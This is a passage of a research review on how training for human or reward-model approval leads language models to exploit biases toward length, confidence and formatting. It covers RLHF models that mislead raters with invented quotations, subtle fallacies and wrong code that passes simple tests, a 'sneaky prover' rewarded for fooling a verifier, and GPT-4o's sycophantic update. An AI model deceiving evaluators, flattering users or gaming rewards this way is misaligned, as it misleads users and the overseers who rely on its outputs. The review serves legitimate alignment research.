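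The method can also correct a preference that already matches people's. The reward models chose structured answers about as often as people did, so training them against structure pushed them below the human rate. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although this could be chance. Developers therefore need people's verdicts on matched pairs before they decide what to penalise. The original training labels favoured both lists and jargon, but people liked the lists and disliked the jargon.

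## What models learn when trained for approval

If tone or length sways raters, a model trained for their approval could learn to exploit that bias, but it might not, or it might learn a more effective way to win approval. Researchers can check by comparing the model's answers before and after training. Some of these studies measured only surface habits such as length. Others used human raters and an answer key, and found that models won approval in ways that a study of style would have missed.

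### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They ran RLHF on Llama-7B, a small model of the time, with three sets of preferences.

| Dataset and source of preferences | Average length, before → after (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate after normal RLHF | Win rate after rewarding length alone |
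|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions, human raters) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (technical questions, upvotes) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (dialogue, automatically generated pairs) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

To estimate how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bin. Gains within a bin must come from something other than length, and on WebGPT they made up almost none of the total gain. This estimate is rough because few answers after training were as short as the earlier ones. But a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which kept the lengths closer together, raised the share only to 15%.

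Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|, where L is a target length

On WebGPT, where the target length was 156 tokens, an answer of that length earned a reward of 1 and a 78-token answer earned 0.5, whatever their content. Language models standing in for human raters compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. On all three datasets, the model trained on length alone beat the starting model about as often as the one trained with a real reward model did.

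Length alone can't explain the wins, though Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-in raters may have favored longer answers. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The model trained on length averaged only 118 tokens but won 56% of the time. Removing the drift penalty raised the average to 167 tokens and lowered the win rate to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to reach its target by describing more. Normal RLHF produced answers nearly twice as long as the 118-token ones, and they won only two percentage points more often.

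It was also hard to stop answers from getting longer. The researchers tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, a deduction for long answers, and leaving long answers out of training. Some of these runs failed to raise the reward at all, and in the rest the answers still ended up longer than the starting model's. The researchers didn't check the answers for factual accuracy, so the experiments don't show whether wrong answers gained more than right ones. How strongly training favours length probably also depends on the reward model, since Fein and colleagues found that several newer ones gave padded answers lower scores.

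### High confidence on right and wrong answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. Two small models gave a wide range of ratings before preference training and mostly high ones afterward.

To find out why, Leng and colleagues made two copies of each answer, adding a confidence rating between 7 and 10 to one and between 0 and 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher rating, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the answer. One of these models was ArmoRM, which supplied most of the labels in the Skywork collection. The reward models also picked the worse answer of a pair much more often once it had a high rating and the better answer had a low one.

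Like the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, these models rewarded confidence even on wrong answers. They probably didn't learn this from how raters reacted to confidence ratings, because preference datasets rarely contain such ratings.

Leng and colleagues also trained two models of their own with ordinary RLHF. Accuracy generally improved, but calibration got worse, as would be expected if the reward penalized hedging.

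The training prompts in these ordinary runs never asked for a confidence rating, so the reward model would seldom have scored answers that contained one. A bias toward high confidence ratings therefore can't have directly caused the overconfidence. A broader habit of sounding sure may have carried over to the ratings, which would fit Hosking and colleagues' observation that Llama 2, after RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. But stating a high number isn't the same as sounding sure, and the study didn't test whether people preferred the higher numbers.

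### Raters with three or ten minutes

A reward model's biases do limited harm if people can spot the bad answers that result. Wen and colleagues tested whether people can do this by asking them to judge outputs from models before and after RLHF, on tasks with known answers.

Besides the programming task described earlier, they used questions from QuALITY about passages averaging 5,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model, Llama-2-7B, had to pick one and argue for it, much as an advocate does in open consultancy. It trained on one of two reward models:

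- a task-specific one, which imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such questions
- a general one, which learned from Chatbot Arena votes

For the human study, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could read the passage as they judged. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it and write their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. They rated their confidence that each answer was correct, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

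| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' errors, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, raters made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

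These figures also give a rough estimate of whether the extra approval went to right or wrong answers. Approval includes all the answers raters accept, while the error rate includes the wrong answers they accept and the right ones they reject. Accepted wrong answers are in both measures, so subtracting the change in the error rate from the change in approval removes them. If the share of right answers stayed the same, then out of every 100 answers, raters accepted about one more right answer with the general reward model, about five fewer with the task-specific one, and about the same number in programming. Nearly all of the extra approval therefore went to wrong answers, which points to error masking rather than a style bonus.

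Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, to make sure the rate hadn't risen merely because the model had stopped making obvious errors. This works well for the reading questions but less well for programs, because a program can lose its obvious bugs and still fail.

Raters put in no less effort after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

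### How the trained models won approval

Wen and colleagues read the answers alongside the raters' comments to see what had changed. On the reading questions, they found three tactics:

- **Fabricated or selective evidence.** Both versions invented evidence, but before RLHF it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one answer about funding for open-access journals, the trained model supplied invented quotations full of economic figures, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. In other cases it picked out genuine lines from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer.
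- **Consistent arguments for wrong answers.** The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave it away. The trained model stuck to its choice.
- **Subtle fallacies.** The trained model's reasoning about causes could look coherent and still be wrong, while the starting model's mistakes were easier to see.

On programming tasks, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of a rater's three to five tests, while wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

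The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them harder to follow and relied on tests instead. The model made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One wrong program, which decided whether a cinema clerk could give everyone change, avoided that mistake and passed five of the rater's tests.

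Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the raters' tests. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, so it learned to pass simple tests, which were the kind raters wrote.

#### Comparison with tone, length and formatting

Most of the tactics on this list change the substance of an answer, unlike the tone words, padding and bullet points in the earlier experiments, which can be added to any answer without changing its claims. An invented quotation adds a claim, and a program that passes simple tests behaves differently from one that doesn't. These tactics worked because they got past raters who checked answers by looking for support in the passage, following the argument or running a few examples.

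The trained programs became less readable, the opposite of what rater biases would suggest. People who compare answers tend to like a tidy layout, but tidy code helped raters find bugs. For a model rewarded for approval, tidy code earned nothing extra if the reward came from tests alone.

Tone doesn't seem to have changed much either, at least in the published examples of reading questions. There, answers from both versions open with "I think Answer A is right" or "I think Answer B is right", an opening the model had learned from the examples it imitated before RLHF.

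This comparison is limited, though, because Wen and colleagues give examples rather than counts for the reading questions, so we don't know how often the model used each tactic or how much approval it brought. They also didn't measure tone or length. Raters' comments can't replace those measurements, because people may not notice that a firm tone swayed them. An answer with an invented statistic is also longer and sounds more authoritative, so a bias towards detail may have helped the model learn to invent statistics.

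Wen and colleagues also trained a detector on the model's internal activity to look for signs of deception. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model built to write flawed code when given a trigger, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the model never represented its answers as false and had only learned which kinds of answer were rewarded.

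### Rewarding the right answer instead

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with R*, the true answer key, as the reward. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. So how misleading the model became depended heavily on the reward, not just on the use of reinforcement learning.

On the reading questions, though, the control's false positive rate was lower partly because its explanations were poor. The reward did not depend on them, so they stayed unconvincing and raters often said they were unsure. In programming, the raters became both more confident and better calibrated.

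Rewarding correctness alone can even make answers harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family only to get school maths problems right. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell right from wrong before this training but did noticeably worse afterwards. The training didn't reward persuasion, so a drop in raters' accuracy doesn't by itself mean that a model has learned to exploit them.

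### What the reward model could see

The most serious criticism of Wen and colleagues' study is that, for the reading questions, neither reward model was given the passage when scoring answers. Each one scored whether the answer was right using only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found this in the study's code when they set out to extend the work, and report it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

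During training, the model saw only about the first 500 tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and it judged that about 86–88% didn't. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Before training, the model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

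Under these conditions, we would expect training to make a model more persuasive but little more accurate. A judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones gives almost no extra reward for a right answer, but it still gives more reward to a more convincing argument.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can't take in texts that long. They also had it reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original.

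To see how much of this came from the passage, the researchers kept the newer model and prompts but restored the old restrictions. Accuracy was barely above chance, so access to the passage made most of the difference.

#### How much of the finding survives

The original researchers replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because a rater with little time can't read a long document for every answer. They also pointed to earlier experiments in which judges didn't see the full text of the story. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, including a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. Such a tool would have exposed the invented quotations.

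They also object that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, which did see part of it, so a reader could easily have assumed the passage was left out for brevity.

The trained model's wrong answers still convinced human raters more often than the starting model's did. Arguments that had persuaded a reward model without the passage also persuaded people who had the passage and three minutes to check the answer. But the critique casts doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce such a model, since most developers would try to give the reward model enough information to recognise a right answer.

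Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so their new runs can't show whether a better-informed reward model would have prevented the harm. Their model was still wrong 28% of the time at the end, and it isn't known whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. They also define reward hacking more strictly, as reward rising while accuracy falls, whereas Wen and colleagues' claim requires only that approval rises while accuracy stays the same. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups, and they don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

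The control's accuracy improved, which is surprising if it used the same shortened passages, because they should have left little room for improvement. The model may have learned from the minority of questions it could answer, or from hints in the wording of the options.

The critique applies less to the programming result, because the reward came from running the code and not from a reward model that lacked information. But the training process cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit encouraged dense code, which would explain the less readable programs without the model having learned to exploit raters. The limit wouldn't obviously explain why wrong programs passed the raters' tests.

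### A model rewarded for wrong answers

Kirchner and colleagues explicitly rewarded a model for being wrong as part of a prover-verifier game. In this game, a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a smaller one (the verifier) learns to predict whether they are correct. The goal is a verifier that accepts a "helpful" prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong solution a "sneaky" prover can produce.

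The same model plays both provers, following an instruction that tells it which role to take. Its reward depends on how a solution's verifier score compares with the average for that problem:

- A solution with a below-average score earns −1.
- A solution with an above-average score earns the amount above average if it suits the role, meaning correct for the helpful prover and wrong for the sneaky one.
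- If it doesn't suit the role, it loses that amount.

A sneaky prover that scores 0.8 above average therefore gains 0.8 if its solution is wrong and loses 0.8 if it is correct. After each round, a new verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier rounds, and the prover starts again against it. The verifier sees one solution at a time, so this setup resembles consultancy. Other researchers have also trained advocates for consultancy.

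In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover learned to write wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones might be correct except for one step, such as turning the problem's words into the wrong equation. When GPT-4 graded each part of the solutions separately, the average grade improved, but the worst part still graded poorly.

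People given 45 seconds per solution also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's work as the rounds went on, though their accuracy stayed fairly high. Kirchner and colleagues warn that these human figures come from a pilot study with design flaws. If the decline is real, the sneaky prover learned to do much the same thing as Wen and colleagues' model, which was to put one subtle flaw in an otherwise coherent argument.

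#### Rewarding only the verifier's score

Another experiment by Kirchner and colleagues more closely resembles a single advocate with no instruction to deceive. The prover was assigned no role, and its reward was the verifier's score. They trained it until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then trained a new verifier on the results and repeated the process.

This is a sharp fall for a model that started out good at school maths, especially since the verifier had learned from problems with known answers. The fall happened because the verifier still had weaknesses, which the prover learned to exploit with enough training. With larger verifiers, the prover became more accurate before it declined. After several rounds of learning from earlier failures, some verifiers remained robust for the full 8,000 training steps.

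The solutions that fooled the verifier may not have fooled people. In another flawed pilot, how accurately people judged these solutions didn't change significantly from round to round. In Wen and colleagues' terms, the prover clearly exploited R^train, but there is no good evidence that it exploited R^human. The experiment also used a small drift penalty and trained until the model broke down. A developer who checked some answers against the key would presumably stop earlier.

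### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured success by how much people's opinions changed. Most of the 76,977 British adults in its three experiments discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which argued for an assigned position. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a percentage scale before and after. Because political positions have no agreed correct answer, the researchers checked the accuracy of individual claims, using language models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 of them.

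To make models more persuasive, researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the other person's view. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This method selects among the persuading model's replies without changing the model, but it favours the same replies that RLHF would reinforce.

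Using a reward model to pick replies increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 percentage points on average. A small Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of the much larger GPT-4o. Models that had already been through a developer's own training gained only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts are more alike, giving the reward model less to choose from. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations brought no significant gain, so the advantage came from choosing replies based on how people were predicted to react.

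The replies chosen by the reward model contained more factual claims, about 1.15 more per conversation for the open models. Similarly, telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use storytelling or appeal to the listener's moral values. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain, so the reward model probably selected for other persuasive features too.

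Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also systematically made them less accurate. This seems related to the bias towards long, detailed answers, and it resembles the detailed falsehoods in Sharma and colleagues' study and the invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' examples.

The drop in accuracy could have happened even if false claims were no more persuasive than true ones. When instructed to use information, a 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. A model that needs that many claims to support an assigned position may run short of true ones and resort to false ones.

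## What deployed chatbots and leaderboards show

In the training experiments, researchers chose the reward and could measure its effects. Companies publish little about the rewards they use to train deployed chatbots, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the finished models and on what a company says after something goes wrong.

### The Llama 4 version that voters saw

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, but that score was for an "experimental chat version" rather than the released model. Maverick rose quickly to second place on the leaderboard, according to a press report copied to the Nexa mailing list, and people who tried the released model couldn't see why it ranked so high.

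The Arena's operators responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's matches. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The operators also added the released version to the Arena. The Decoder reported that by 12 April it ranked 32nd, behind older models such as GPT-4o.

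Meta told The Verge that it experimented with many versions and that the Llama 4 model it entered in the Arena was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules didn't expressly forbid customised models, and that Meta had correctly labelled this one "Experimental". The Arena's operators replied that Meta's reading of the policy didn't match what they expected from developers, and said they were updating the rules. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself.

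Two versions of one model probably contain similar knowledge, so a fall of 30 places suggests that voters responded largely to the style of the experimental version's answers. Chen and colleagues found that the experimental version dropped in rank once they controlled for formatting, length, emoji and emotional tone. In their regression, length had by far the largest coefficient (0.238), compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and almost zero for emoji. If the same pattern holds for this model, the emoji that people noticed did little to raise its score, and the extra length did much more.

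Meta's announcement describes how it trained the Llama 4 models in general, but not what it did differently for the chat version. The longer answers may also have been more useful. As with other Arena votes, there is no answer key to show whether wrong answers gained more than right ones.

### Choosing the version that voters like best

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on the main Arena in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on its leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 on the main Arena between January and March. A company could test many variants this way and publish only the one with the best score. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so outsiders don't know whether Meta's experimental version scored highest among the variants it tested.

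A company that picks whichever of its models scores best on the Arena is optimising for voters' preferences, even if it never trains on their votes. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar method to make a model more persuasive, having a reward model choose among a dozen drafts of each reply. The company chooses among whole models instead, using scores from voters.

Suppose that accuracy and style vary independently across 27 variants, and that the standard deviation in Arena score is 10 points from accuracy and 30 from style. The best of 27 draws from a bell curve lies about two standard deviations above the average, so the winner would score about 63 points more than a typical variant. About 57 of those points would come from style and only 6 from accuracy. The company could select for style in this way without intending to exploit anyone, simply by releasing the variant that scored highest.

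Selection is weaker than training, though, because the company can only choose among variants it has already built. Doubling the number of variants from 27 to 54 would raise the winner's expected lead by only about 0.3 standard deviations.

#### Luck and real differences

Scores also vary by chance, which benefits a company that can withhold its worse results. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where several of them work. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. On the usual Elo scale, that 38-point lead means winning about 55% of matches. The margins of error for these two versions overlap slightly, so some of the gap may also be chance.

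LMArena disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly notes that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected noise, but being able to publish only the higher score is still an advantage.

The two sides also disagree about how much testing several variants raises a score. Singh and colleagues' figures come from a simulation and are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that such gains depend on how widely the researchers chose to spread the simulated scores. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

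New votes remove luck but not an advantage that voters really respond to, because the new voters are likely to share the old voters' tastes. LMArena argues that any larger gain must come from a substantially better model, and that helping companies find their best models is good. This is reasonable if the model that voters prefer is the better one, but a model they prefer for its padding will keep its score under new votes just as well.

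LMArena also denies secretly favouring some developers. It says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. It also says it always meant to publish results only for publicly available models, a limit stated in its *Leaderboard Policy* as updated in September 2025. Applied strictly, this limit would keep a version like Meta's off the leaderboard, but a company can still test many variants and release its favourite.

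Developers can also train on data from the Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena's requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how many more human votes the model would have won.

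### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Leaderboard votes come from people testing models, but OpenAI had a similar problem with feedback from its own users. It finished rolling out a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

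The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). OpenAI calls this an early assessment and hasn't said how much weight each reward had.

A modest change in the weights of two rewards can change which answer scores higher overall. In a hypothetical case, the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.2 above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs reward has the rest, the candid answer leads by 0.13. If the primary reward's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.08 with the same scores.

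The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, so their feedback didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI's automated tests also generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. It launched the update because of the users' positive reactions and later called that decision wrong.

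In Wen and colleagues' terms, this looks like a gap between what people approve (R^human) and what the developers want (R*). Modeling users' clicks more accurately wouldn't have closed it, since the users themselves liked the answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The buttons also resemble open consultancy more closely than Arena votes do, because someone clicking thumbs-up has usually seen one answer and no argument against it.

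#### Flattery without confidence

This episode is evidence about flattery, which is distinct from a confident tone. A flattering answer depends on what the user believes or wants, whereas a confident one sounds sure regardless. For example, "You may well be right" flatters with a hedge, while "No, ethanol boils at 78 °C" is confident without flattering. Sharma and colleagues also treated agreement with the user and an authoritative tone as separate features.

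OpenAI doesn't report that the update hedged less or made more factual errors. Its account supports the broader idea that a model trained on approval can learn to exploit a human weakness, but it doesn't show whether models learn to exploit a preference for assertive answers.

Storyboard18's *OpenAI lets users control ChatGPT's enthusiasm and emoji use* (2025) reports that OpenAI added separate settings for enthusiasm, emoji, headers and lists in December 2025. Such settings suit matters of taste, like the choice between lists and paragraphs, on which raters are split, but they wouldn't suit certainty, which should depend on how likely the answer is to be right.

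### How current models word their wrong answers

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) examines how sure models sound when they are wrong. In May 2026, the researchers put 142 factual questions with known answers to five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question twice, once in full and once without a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two raters then marked the answers and noted any hedges, which the models had not been asked to provide.

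Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". Another 73.2% either made plain statements or used mild qualifiers such as "likely" and "generally", so some of the answers counted as unhedged did express a little doubt. The scarcity of emphatic wording fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that explicit claims of certainty gained nothing over plain statements.

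The hedges carried some information. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time and an unhedged one 40%. But a reader who checked every hedged answer and accepted the others would still miss three-quarters of the errors.

When the key detail was left out, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and answered the rest. Their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but they hedged their wrong answers only slightly more often (27%, up from 22%), a difference that could be due to chance. They mentioned the missing context or stated what they had assumed in just 6% of the answers they gave.

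These percentages depend on the questions, some of which came from a test designed to trip models up. The instructions also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged caveats. The raters agreed poorly about hedging at first and had to score it again. Sadi and colleagues tested no proprietary models, so the figures may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. They also didn't compare models before and after training on raters' preferences, so they can't say whether that training removed hedges.

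### Other reasons a model might sound sure

Tests that reward guessing could produce some of the same behaviour. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in *Nature* in 2026, as Sadi and colleagues explain. If a test counts only correct answers, "I don't know" scores zero, while a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 on average. A developer who trains or selects models for high scores will therefore get models that guess. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure.

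This explains why models answer questions that they should decline or query, but it explains missing hedges less well. A program that checks answers against a key would normally give "probably 78 °C" and "78 °C" the same mark, so it gives a model no reason to drop the "probably", whereas raters who mark down hedges do. Still, practising on thousands of test questions may get a model used to short, plain answers, and both pressures could act on the same model.

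A model may also be poor at putting uncertainty into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, the results of simulated forecasts and asked them to pick the best of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A second list, for uncertainty, ran from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The models generally made the same choices when shown the same numbers, but the choices often didn't follow the order of the numbers, especially for uncertainty. Supplying the key statistics directly didn't fix this.

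The task offered no reward for convincing anyone, so a misleading tone needn't mean that a model is trying to win approval. But most of the nine models were small, and preference training may have contributed to the poor choice of words.

Open weights let outsiders run a model but don't show which rewards shaped it, so they don't settle the question. A better test would ask one model the same questions at three points: before preference training, after it, and after further training on problems with checkable answers. If the model stopped hedging its wrong answers mainly during preference training, raters' tastes would be the more likely cause. Developers can save a copy of the model at each stage, but for the most widely used chatbots, outsiders usually get only the final version.

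## Whether correcting the judge removes the opening

Developers who know that a judge favours some feature can remove that preference from the reward and retrain the model. If people then stop accepting the model's wrong answers, the model was probably exploiting that preference. If they still accept them, the model has another way of convincing them.

Few tests check whether people accept fewer wrong answers after the judge is corrected. Most measure style, such as whether answers got shorter, or how well the corrected reward model predicts preference labels. Both can improve even if people accept just as many wrong answers.

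### Taking length out of the reward

The simplest correction changes the training data. To train ChatGLM, a Chinese chatbot, Hou, Niu and colleagues (*ChatGLM-RLHF*, 2024) grouped preference pairs by the difference in length between the two answers. Within each group, they balanced the pairs that the longer answer won against those it lost. If the longer answer won 55 pairs and lost 45, for example, dropping ten of its wins would leave 45 of each, so length would no longer predict the winner.

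The larger ChatGLM model's answers still grew from 306 to 380 tokens after reinforcement learning, and to 411 with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The smaller model's answers shrank slightly with reinforcement learning but grew by two-thirds with DPO. Hou and colleagues don't report a run without the balancing, so we can't tell how much growth it prevented.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* first lets a reward model learn the length bias. A small network then learns to predict the reward model's score from the answer's length alone. The reward model trains on human choices again, with a penalty if its scores correlate with the small network's predictions. The two models take turns training. The predicted score rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a fixed deduction per token would probably penalize long answers too much.

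The table gives the share of pairs on which each reward model agreed with the human raters:

| Reward model | All pairs | Pairs where raters chose the longer answer | Pairs where raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

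Overall agreement barely changed, but the corrected models relied much less on length. When the researchers used the Qwen reward models to label pairs for DPO, the correction cut the trained model's answers from 254 to 174 tokens. With GPT-4 as judge, its win rate against the starting model rose from 62% to 67%. None of these results measure whether the answers are true. A reward model that perfectly copied raters who overlook false statements would score 100% in the table.

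*Beyond Reward Hacking* sorts answers into bins by length and penalises the reward model if the distribution of its scores differs between bins. The same method works for other features, and its clearest result is on flattery. The researchers added "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. A model trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 93% of test questions. The better of two corrected versions reduced this to 20%.

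However, the user's suggested answer in these questions was always correct, so the phrase was true. The test shows that the method can change style by removing a phrase. For length, the study reports only win rates and how the corrected reward models rank short and long answers.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

*Reward Bias Substitution* tests whether correcting one bias in a judge leads a model to exploit another. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with a recent reward model and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8.

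| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those scores and length would have considered the correction a success. The model also didn't become significantly more sycophantic.

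One likely reason is that hedging takes words. If "I'm not sure, but I think" takes seven tokens, it lowers the reward by 0.56 points at the strongest penalty, and the model can avoid that loss by dropping the phrase without changing its answer. The experiment doesn't show that sounding more confident recovered the lost reward, though. Accuracy also fell far more than confidence rose, so much of the harm may have come from cutting useful content.

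Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score computed this way can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. The policy will write answers that aren't in the set, and which ones depends partly on the starting model, so the same corrected reward model can improve one policy and harm another.

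One published correction reduced the average correlation between reward and answer length from 0.32 to 0.04 in data pooled across many questions. But among answers to the same question, the four leading reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. The pooled figure was misleading because training compares answers to the same question.

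The paper recommends training a policy on the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to pick the best of many answers, and then measuring correctness together with length, confidence and sycophancy. It surveys 30 published methods, and none came with all the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere.

### Modelling each rater's bias

Instead of rebalancing the labels, developers can estimate how biased the raters are. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each rater k:

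P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ(δ(A) − δ(B)))

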